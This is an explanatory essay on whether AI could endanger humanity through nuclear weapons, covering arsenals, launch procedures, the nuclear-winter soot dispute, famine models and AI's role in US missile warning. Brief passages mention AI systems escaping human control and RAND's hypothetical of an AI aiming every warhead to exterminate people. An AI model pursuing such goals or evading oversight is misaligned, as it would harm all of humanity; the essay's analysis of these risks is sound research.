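# Whether AI could threaten humanity's existence through nuclear weapons

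## The claim, the nuclear arsenals and the meaning of "existential"

Nine states own nuclear weapons, which get their explosive power from splitting or fusing atoms. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once required a human mind, such as identifying objects in satellite images, writing software or comparing plans. Armed forces are using AI for a growing number of tasks, and people in arms control, physics and AI companies have begun to ask what happens as its uses get closer to nuclear weapons. This has led to a broad claim that AI endangers human survival mainly because it could help set off existing nuclear weapons, while its other harms, such as lost jobs, are of a kind that policy can manage.

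The claim has three stated premises. The first is that nuclear stockpiles (the warheads that states hold for military use, whether on missiles, at bomber bases or in storage) can already kill vast numbers of people within hours. The second is that AI is entering nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The third is that most other harms from AI unfold slowly enough for governments to see them and correct course. To reach a conclusion about human survival, the claim needs two more premises, which its supporters seldom state. A large nuclear war would have to be capable of ending humanity, not just killing a great part of it. The other ways people fear AI could cause extinction, such as engineered diseases or AI systems that escape human control, would also have to be less dangerous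 than the nuclear one.

No well-known person or body combines all of this in exactly that form, though several come close. In *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, Ghose's April 2026 interview for the website Live Science, the physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross considers nuclear war the main threat to humanity's survival. He adds that a military with twenty minutes to decide on a launch may be tempted to leave the decision to AI because it is fast, even though it sometimes makes things up. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and people from the AI industry met at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and adopted the declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). They wrote that AI built into nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement in a crisis, or even replaces it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington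 research and advocacy group, took part in the meeting and argued two months later, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that governments can no longer handle AI and nuclear war as separate problems.

Each of them departs from the claim somewhere. Kimball counts two "existential challenges", AI and nuclear war, while the claim allows only one. The laureates want limits on AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight, whether or not those systems are connected to missiles. They also don't share the claim's view that job losses are manageable. They expect mass job loss, and mention it in the same sentence as sharper economic competition between nuclear-armed states. Many AI researchers treat extinction from AI and nuclear war as separate risks. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* quotes a one-sentence statement that names both, which hundreds of leading figures in the field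 signed in May 2023.

The milder half of the claim also has other supporters. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) reports that many senior officials and technology executives admit to a temporary decline in white-collar employment but insist that AI will prove enormously beneficial in time. Klare does not share their confidence. The third premise relies on the decline being temporary, which is a forecast.

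The premise that AI is entering command and control is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because every nuclear-armed state keeps those systems secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that AI clearly contributes to the development and operation of many of them. Specialists' working assumption is that it mostly does supporting jobs: predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and routine monitoring of the forces. If so, AI has little part so far in launch authority, targeting or advice to leaders in a crisis. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. The two accounts are compatible, since Kimball is describing where AI is heading rather than where it mostly is now, but neither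 rests on an inspection of any system.

### The arsenals

The capacity to kill is easier to document. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, publishes a running count of the world's warheads. Its *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) gives a total of roughly 12,187 at the beginning of 2026.

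| State | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
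| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

"Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe. India's 12 come from SIPRI's table, as reported in The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*; Hans Kristensen and colleagues print a zero for India but include the 12 in their totals. SIPRI's world figures otherwise match the Federation's, but Kristensen and Matt Korda produce both, so the match is not independent confirmation. The estimates are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, required the two states to exchange data on their deployed warheads and launchers. Both stopped doing so publicly in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. France announced in early 2026 that it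 would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal.

Only some deployed warheads are ready to fire immediately. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles and ready for use at short notice. Nearly all of these belong to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. According to SIPRI, China and India may now occasionally mount a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. For a war that starts by mistake, the number on high alert matters most, because warheads in a storage bunker have to be moved to a launcher before anyone can use them. A typical strategic warhead is several times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 and killed on the order of 100,000 people.

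The world had far more of these weapons in 1986, about 70,300. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use has risen for nine years running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

### Deterrence, and who can order a launch

States keep nuclear weapons ready to fire so that they can deter attacks by threatening retaliation. In theory, a government will hold back from attacking if it expects the victim to strike back with unbearable force. For this to work, enough of the victim's weapons must survive the first strike, and the attacker must believe that the victim would use them. Missile submarines supply much of this surviving force, called a second-strike force, because they are very hard to find at sea. Missiles in silos sit at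 known coordinates, so a counterforce attack, which targets weapons rather than cities, could destroy many of them on the ground. A state that fears this can fire its silo missiles while the enemy's warheads are still in the air. This practice, called launch on warning, saves the missiles from destruction, but it means starting a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, before any bomb has exploded.

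People have long disputed how much credit deterrence deserves for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. UChicago News reported that a group including 13 Nobel laureates, meeting in Chicago in July 2025, granted that fear had helped preserve some stability but called a permanent reliance on it "a reckless gamble". The 2026 declaration calls on states to move away from launch on warning and to give leaders longer to decide. Both changes would leave deterrence in place for now, because a leader who trusts that the country's submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is real and still retaliate.

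In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers may take part, but neither Congress nor the secretary of defense has to agree. The rule that two people must act together applies to the crews who carry out the order, not to the president's decision. Russian doctrine also reserves the decision for the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff have communications briefcases like the president's, but outsiders do not know for certain whether one of them must also send a code before an order takes effect.

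China publishes less than either. Its nuclear forces are under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which commands the armed forces. The public does not know whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need other party leaders to agree. The physical state of the weapons may matter more than who has the authority to launch them. Kristensen and Korda believe that China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, and its early-warning system is still under development. In practice, therefore, China cannot yet launch most of its nuclear force within minutes of an alarm.

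### From detection to decision

Outsiders know the American procedure best, though the government keeps exact timings secret and public reconstructions use round figures. A missile launched from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes, or less.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motors within about a minute of launch. Officers at the warning centre in Colorado then spend a few minutes judging whether the signal is real. They look for confirmation from ground radars, which cannot detect a land-based missile until it has climbed above their horizon, well into its flight. If the warning still appears real, an emergency call connects the president with senior commanders. An officer describes the response options, which military planners have prepared in advance. The president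 chooses one and reads out a code from a card to prove identity. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the choice as a short coded order. Crews in the missile fields check the order against codes in their safes, and the missiles can leave their silos a few minutes later. Submarines take somewhat longer to launch their missiles, and no one can recall either kind of missile after launch.

Allowing for the time needed to assess the warning and to transmit and carry out a launch order, a president who wants to fire the silo missiles before they are lost has about ten minutes to decide, possibly fewer. If a submarine's missile is aimed at Washington, there may be almost no time. Gross's figure of twenty minutes was a passing remark, and it fits the whole warning period better than the time available for the decision. *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' summary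 of talks to young scientists, reports that Gross used the same figure for the warning time of weapons on alert at the end of the Cold War.

Kimball and others warn that AI will compress the time for human judgement. AI cannot shorten a missile's flight, so it could affect a decision like the one above only by changing how long the assessment takes, what the president sees at the end of it, or the pace of the crisis or conventional war that came before the alarm.

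### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

People who discuss these dangers use "existential" loosely. In the AI industry the usual shorthand is p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe of this order. Some people who quote such a number mean literal human extinction, and others include a collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). So two people can give the same figure and be talking about different events. Three terms keep them apart:

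- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.
- A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors able to recover.

A nuclear war that killed half the people on Earth and left the other half able to rebuild would be worse than anything in recorded history. It would be a global catastrophe, but it would not support a claim that humanity's existence is at stake. The line between the second and third terms is hard to draw in practice, because it depends on what survivors do over centuries, and nobody has seen a worldwide industrial society try to rebuild. Some philosophers use "existential catastrophe" more broadly, to cover any permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as under a tyranny that never ends. That broader meaning has little bearing on the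 nuclear question.

The organisers of the July 2026 meeting wanted to address how AI and nuclear weapons "create new existential risks", in the words of *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), published by Pugwash, a long-standing organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear arms. Neither the declaration nor Kimball's article defines "existential". Much of the danger they describe would undoubtedly be a global catastrophe, but they do not address whether it would also threaten humanity's existence.

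### The arithmetic of AI's contribution

How much AI adds to the risk of extinction by the nuclear route depends on a difference and a product:

AI's contribution = [P(large nuclear war with AI) − P(large nuclear war without AI)] × P(extinction given such a war)

P is the probability over a fixed period, which is the same for every term. "Large" means strategic use, which involves large-scale attacks on an enemy's homeland, rather than tactical use, which is limited and aimed at military targets in a theatre of war. Readers concerned with existential catastrophe in the wider sense can replace extinction with it in the last factor. This can only raise the factor or leave it unchanged, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe.

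The bracket contains a subtraction because nuclear war was possible long before AI. Gross estimates the yearly probability of nuclear war and attributes it mainly to the disappearance of arms control treaties, the war in Europe, and the difficulty of keeping nine nuclear powers in balance. Even if that estimate were exactly right, it would measure the danger in today's world, not how much lower the danger would be without AI. The difference could even be negative, because software that caught false alarms more reliably than a tired officer does would make war less likely.

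"Without AI" could mean either a world in which nobody had built the technology or one in which states keep it out of nuclear command and the forces around it. The second comparison is more useful to a government deciding what to allow. But it leaves out indirect effects such as the economic rivalry that worries the laureates, which would continue even if states banned AI from every missile base.

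The formula also simplifies. It treats AI as changing how likely a war is and not how deadly it would be. If AI made wars bigger as well, say by helping commanders to fire more warheads before communications failed, the full change in risk would have a second term:

P(large nuclear war without AI) × [P(extinction given a war with AI) − P(extinction given a war without AI)]

Adding this to the first product gives the whole difference exactly, provided the first product's last factor is taken from the world with AI. Most of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns the chance of war, so it makes sense to start with the shorter version.

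Splitting a risk into factors is common in national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), for example, treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Because the factors are multiplied, one that is near zero keeps the risk low even if the others are high. AI could therefore make nuclear war much more likely without threatening the species, if such a war would leave survivors. A nuclear war might also be able to end humanity while AI hardly changes the odds of one.

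Each factor therefore needs its own evidence, from different fields. Evidence for the bracket comes from past false alarms, military doctrine, experiments on how people and machines behave under pressure, and whatever outsiders can learn about command systems. Evidence for the last factor comes from research on fires, climate, harvests and the survival of small populations. This includes research on nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. A war game in which a machine recommends a strike gives no information about whether people in New Zealand could feed themselves two years later. The warhead counts help estimate how bad a war could get, but are almost no help in estimating how AI changes its likelihood.

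Neither kind of evidence can be direct, because there has been no large nuclear war and nobody can rerun the past decade without AI. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* similarly points out that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which leaves any estimate deeply uncertain. The best anyone can do is reason from near misses, models and experiments, and keep track of which factor each of them informs.

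## Whether a large nuclear war could end humanity

The probability that a large nuclear war would cause human extinction depends mainly on how severe the resulting famine would be. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the subject since the early 1980s, gave rough estimates for a lecture at Stanford University in October 2026. According to the published summary, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and radioactive fallout might kill a tenth as many. Crop failure and the breakdown of society might kill ten times as many people as the explosions, which would approach the population of the planet. Toon considers deaths from explosions relatively easy to calculate and deaths from famine very hard. He is a leading proponent of the nuclear winter theory, and some other scientists expect a much smaller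 famine.

### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion releases most of its energy as heat and a shock wave. The heat burns people and can set fire to materials kilometres away. The shock wave knocks down buildings and can blow out some of the fires, but it also leaves smouldering rubble that starts others.

These effects kill people near the targets, and most people do not live near one. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues considered a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 explosions, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that it would directly kill 360 million people, or about one person in nineteen.

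Fallout reaches further. When a warhead explodes near the ground, it sucks up soil and debris, which become radioactive and come down over the following day, mostly downwind. Finer particles travel around the world. As a rule of thumb, the radiation dose rate drops to a tenth after seven hours and a hundredth after two days. People with solid shelter and two weeks of supplies could therefore avoid most of the early dose, though some contamination of soil and food would last for decades.

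An attack on missile silos would produce the most fallout, because destroying a buried silo takes an explosion at or near the ground. But silos tend to be in thinly populated areas with little to burn. Warheads aimed at cities usually explode higher up, causing less local fallout and much more fire. A given warhead is therefore unlikely to cause both the most fallout and the most fire.

### How smoke could dim the sun

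Fires in a bombed city can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upward. How long the smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has no rain, and particles there can stay up for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it can keep rising after the fire is out. Smoke from Canadian forest fires did this in 2017, climbing from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months.

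If enough soot reached the stratosphere, the land below would cool quickly. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, rainfall would be disrupted within two weeks, and the oceans would cool more slowly but could stay cooler for decades after the soot had gone. Researchers have estimated that a US-Russian war would cause severe cooling even with today's smaller arsenals. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, cites simulations in which the world cools at least as much as it did in the coldest period of the last ice age.

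The hot soot would also damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. For the first few years the soot would block much of that light, so the harm would come later, as the sky cleared while the ozone was still thin. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) treats this as an additional and possibly persistent burden, which survivors would face just as their harvests began to recover.

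### The famine estimates

In the 1980s an international scientific committee examined the food supply of 15 countries with about 63 per cent of the world's people, and made simpler estimates for 120 other countries. Its chapter *Food Availability After Nuclear War* concluded that food shortages could cause more deaths than any other effect of the war. People could starve even in countries that took no part in it.

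Xia and colleagues produced the estimates people now quote most often. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war between the US and Russia. They used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and catches of sea fish. Finally, they used United Nations food statistics to convert the losses into calories available per person in each country.

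| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads | Power of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
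| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, crop calories fall by an average of 7 per cent over the first five years, more than in any drop since the UN began keeping records in 1961. They fall by up to 50 per cent in the largest India-Pakistan war, and by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years after the US-Russian war. News reports such as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* led with the 5 billion people who would be at risk of death in this worst case.

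The last column is calculated from food supplies, so it needs some care when read as a forecast of deaths. It uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. It assumes that international trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on and the rest nothing. Real governments would probably share food less efficiently, which would raise the toll. The model also assumes that farmers have plenty of fuel and fertiliser, which they might not. On the other hand, it leaves out responses that could lower the toll, such as switching to hardier crops or building factories to make food without sunlight.

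Later work on single crops has produced similar results. Yuning Shi of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues simulated maize at 38,572 locations for the same range of soot, as PreventionWeb reported in 2025. Maize production fell by about 7 per cent in the mildest case and 80 per cent in the worst, where ultraviolet damage reduced it by a further 7 percentage points some years later. Because both sets of results depend on the same soot estimates, their agreement doesn't show that those estimates are right, and an error in them would affect both.

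### The dispute over soot

Xia's team took its soot figures from earlier work rather than simulating burning cities. In that work, Toon and others, including the Rutgers climate scientist Alan Robock, estimated how much burnable material cities contain and how much of the smoke would get past the rain clouds.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found instead that there would be no nuclear winter in the standard case of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs used on India and Pakistan. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) models the fireball, the fire and the smoke column in detail before simulating the climate. Most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. Only 0.2 million of about 3.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, compared with the 5 million that the Rutgers and Colorado researchers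 use for the same war.

The two camps differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) points out. They largely agree on what a given mass of stratospheric soot would do to the climate. Robock and his colleagues objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had put too little fuel in their simulated city, set the wind speed too high, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulation too soon. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), Reisner's team had modelled the area around a country club in Atlanta. The centre of Karachi or Mumbai would have much more to burn. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues ran the fire again with a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speed of 2.4 metres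 per second as low enough for a firestorm. They accepted that cloud heat needed more work.

When water vapour in a smoke column condenses, it releases heat, which pushes the column higher. In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, simulated firestorms with and without this effect. The smoke rose much higher with it, and a relative humidity of about 50 per cent was enough for soot to reach the stratosphere. Much of the world is that humid for most of the year. This weakens the Los Alamos result considerably, but it does not establish the higher figures, because a moist column also produces rain, and nobody knows how much soot the rain would wash out.

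The amount of fuel may matter even more. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear warheads, simulated the same 100-bomb war with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot soon washed out of the atmosphere and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, as in past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth. The effect lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations. Each camp could therefore be right about some cities, depending on how much fuel they contain.

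Ross attributes the disagreement to the institutions scientists work for. Since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly played them down, and the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that a severe nuclear winter would discredit. This is a fair warning about incentives, but it can't settle how high smoke rises. The Livermore result also fits the pattern poorly, because a weapons laboratory found that fires in dense cities could cause global cooling. The university researchers have commitments too. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) credits the theory with an important political effect, and all six people who wrote it also worked on the 2022 famine paper or on the soot and climate estimates behind that paper.

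A National Academies committee reviewed the whole chain of events, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and did not take a side. It ran no models of its own and left out fallout, which was outside its assignment. It concluded that scientists understand the climate's response relatively well, but fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much less well. It also noted that uncertainty accumulates along the chain, so no one can yet predict precisely how a particular war would affect society. The committee recommended that different research groups run the same cases through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

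That has not happened on any large scale. As of October 2026, no federal agency had set up a research programme and nobody had measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to the summary of Toon's lecture. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations scientific panel is reviewing the evidence. Ross expects the panel's report in 2027, the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

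### A worked example

The largest of the National Academies' four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads. It assumes that states use about half of their arsenals and keep the rest to deter other enemies, whereas some older studies assumed that states would use everything. Suppose that 1,400 of these warheads explode over cities and industrial areas, and the other 600 over silos and remote bases, where there is little to burn.

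1. **Soot.** In Xia's US-Russian war, 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, or about 34,000 tonnes each. At that rate, 1,400 warheads produce about 48 million tonnes, almost the same as Xia's 47-million-tonne case.
2. **Calories.** Crop calories in that case fall by up to half.
3. **Famine.** About 37 per cent of people have no food by the end of the second year. In today's population of about 8.3 billion, that is 3.1 billion people.
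4. **Survivors.** If the explosions kill another 300 million, about 4.9 billion people remain.

The same warheads might produce much less soot. In the Los Alamos simulation, each bomb put about one twenty-fifth as much soot into the stratosphere. Applying that ratio here is crude, because the bombs were smaller, but it gives about 2 million tonnes. Harvests would then fall by less than 7 per cent, and close to 8 billion people could survive if trade and government kept functioning.

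| | Los Alamos soot rate | Xia's soot rate | Xia's full US-Russian war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on cities | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Soot (million tonnes) | 2 | 48 | 150 |
| Fall in crop calories | under 7% | up to 50% | about 90% |
| Survivors after two years | about 8 billion | 4.9 billion | 1.2 billion |

The least certain quantifiable step is how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. It changes the death toll by about 3 billion people for the same number of warheads. It matters much less to whether humanity would go extinct, because more than a billion people survive even in the right-hand column. Extinction would require something to kill all of them too, and none of these models includes a process that would.

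### Where people could survive

All four of the National Academies' scenarios are set in the northern hemisphere. Most nuclear-armed states and their allies are also there, so *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions would fare in global disasters, rates the north as highly vulnerable to nuclear war and the south as likely to do better. Remote islands are also unlikely targets. Soot would spread to the southern hemisphere, but the surrounding ocean would limit the cooling there. In Xia's scenario of a US-Russian war, most countries cannot feed their people, but Australia still can, largely on its wheat. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Xia and colleagues add that both countries would probably see many refugees.

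New Zealand has been studied in the most detail. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, which plans farming in and around a mid-sized city, uses estimates from Xia's team that the country's crop yields would be about 92 per cent of normal with 5 million tonnes of soot and 39 per cent with 150 million. A study by another group, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, found that wheat and carrots were the frost-resistant crops that would need the least land to feed the whole country if all trade ended. But New Zealand's current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 71 per cent short of its needs in the worst case. Farmers would have to plant far more of them quickly, and fuel could be scarce because the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022. The 71 per cent figure leaves out milk powder and frozen meat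 awaiting export, and animals that could go on eating grass.

Stored food would help for a while. At the end of a typical season, the world has three to four months' worth of grain. That could feed 1.2 billion people for about two years, but more than 8 billion would need it in the first months, and much of it is in the countries most likely to be at war.

Some researchers have also studied "resilient foods", which people could produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether these foods, together with hardy crops, could make up a balanced diet after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. The findings are somewhat encouraging, but they depend on how far industry, energy supplies and trade keep working. Sugar factories,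 for example, need electricity and spare parts. Seaweed and grazing animals need less, so they may be a better guide to what an isolated population could eat.

### RAND's case against extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI system could kill everyone if that were its goal. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered nuclear weapons as one possible means and concluded that a single nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction.

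Vermeer gives reasons to doubt that a nuclear war could end humanity in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an AI system aimed every warhead at the places with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. A few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover.

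In the test, the attacker had every warhead in the world and aimed to kill everyone. A real war, in which governments choose military targets and stop when they can, should be less deadly. The conclusion is therefore more convincing for accidental wars and wars between states, which are the ones most people worry about.

Toon uses the asteroid impact as a warning because it was physically similar to nuclear winter and wiped out about 75 per cent of known species. But a 2017 simulation of the impact by Toon and colleagues used 15,000 million tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in Xia's worst war. Even if every warhead in the world's military stockpiles hit a city and produced soot at Xia's rate, the total would be about 330 million tonnes, and in practice the attackers would run out of large cities first. This doesn't prove that people would survive, because nobody knows how much soot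 it would take to kill them all. But about a quarter of species survived the asteroid, and people can also store food and plan ahead.

The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago is another comparison. Scientists once thought it had nearly wiped out early humans, but more recent evidence suggests it did not. However, those people were hunter-gatherers who did not depend on supply chains as people do today.

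RAND sounded less confident a year earlier. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US government, said that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction". Moon also worked on the nuclear part of that assessment. The two statements are compatible, because extinction can be possible and still unlikely, and Vermeer says only that some people would "probably" survive.

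### Collapse and recovery

RAND's researchers deliberately looked only at extinction. An existential catastrophe can also leave survivors, if humanity never recovers, and their finding does not cover that case.

A nuclear war could lead to collapse even if it didn't cool the climate. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that modern food, water, energy and financial systems depend on one another so closely that even a limited nuclear war could set off failures far from any explosion. A country might have enough grain in its ports but no fuel to move it. The National Academies describe similar chains of failure, but note that links between countries can also bring help, and that people might respond to scarcity by cooperating or by hoarding. The risk of such failures is the main reason to doubt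 survivor counts like those in the worked example, including the optimistic one, because they are estimates of who could eat if institutions kept working.

The claim that civilization would never recover is much stronger than the claim that it would collapse. In most of these scenarios billions of people would survive, many of them in southern countries whose cities, universities and libraries no one had bombed. The soot would clear within about a decade. Survivors would not have to rediscover antibiotics or electricity, and they could salvage refined metal from ruined cities. Recovery could still be slow, because people have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, and it is not clear how a society would rebuild industry without it. But I do not know of a detailed explanation of why billions of people, or even hundreds of millions, would never recover.

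The more plausible routes to extinction involve a second disaster. A war like the one in the worked example would leave half of the arsenals for a possible second war, and RAND's conclusion covers only a single nuclear winter. A weakened world would also be less able to contain a pandemic or keep peace between states short of food. Future arsenals could be larger. Readers of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an essay on a forum for people who study such risks, pointed out that the world once had more than 70,000 warheads and might build that many again. The essay's writer agreed to limit the claim to present-day risks.

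Few people have estimated the chance that a large nuclear war would cause extinction, but a rough figure can be derived from a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. Experts gave a median probability of 8 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.55 per cent that they would cause extinction. Forecasters with strong track records gave 4 per cent and 0.074 per cent. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure implies that a war killing at least a tenth of humanity would have about a 7 per cent chance of ending it according to the experts, and about 2 per cent according to the forecasters. Dividing medians is only approximate, and the participants had to rely on the same disputed soot estimates as everyone else.

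## AI in missile warning and launch decisions

AI's effect on the chance of nuclear war depends partly on which jobs it does between a sensor's first signal and a launch order. The American command system consists of more than 200 programmes, and AI matters far more in some than in others. An error in software that schedules repairs might ground a bomber, while an error in missile-warning software could lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

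### Where AI is in use

Most of the public evidence concerns the United States. Much of it comes from a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises what they said. The workshop was unclassified, so the summary cannot serve as a complete list of what the military has installed.

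Some of what the participants called AI is decades old. In "classic" AI, programmers write the rules themselves, such as a rule to flag any heat source that exceeds a certain brightness and speed. In machine learning, a program finds its own patterns in a large set of examples. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text or images. People can read and check written rules, but even experts often cannot explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer.

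The first function is sensing, in which computers process raw signals from satellites and radars. American forces have used narrow AI tools for years to process early-warning data and intercepted signals. The United States is probably also exploring machine learning, which could detect unusual readings in the warning data or find missile launchers in satellite images. In the next step, classic AI already merges data from several command centres into one picture. The specialists considered this low-risk. They worried more about adding generative AI, because it could invent details that mislead the officers who rely on the picture.

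Officers then assess whether the attack is real. No public evidence shows that AI makes that judgement for them, but the systems they use are changing. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, described some of the changes in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Strategic Command was working with Space Command, which manages the sensors, on warning and attack assessment for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Interceptors have to react faster than a president does, so a warning network that serves both could automate more of the data processing behind a launch decision.

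Military planners prepare the president's options long before a crisis. AI could help them write or update the plans, but the specialists rated planning, targeting and advice to leaders among the riskier uses, because there is little real data to check the results against. Conventional forces have gone much further in using AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American commanders relied heavily on an AI targeting system called Maven in the war against Iran, and got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Nuclear and conventional forces share some sensors and communications, so a tool the military adopts for one can affect the other.

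The last function is sending the order. AI could help to confirm that a message is genuine or to keep communications working when an enemy jams them. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, spoke of its value for secure communications. AI is not to be given launch authority itself. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. But as of mid-2025 the specialists knew of no official guidance or measures for judging whether a proposed use of AI would compromise those safeguards.

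There is almost no public evidence about how Russia uses AI in any of these functions. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the Cold War. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes both Russia and China as modernising their nuclear arsenals and trying to bring AI into their armed forces, but this does not establish that either has put AI into missile warning.

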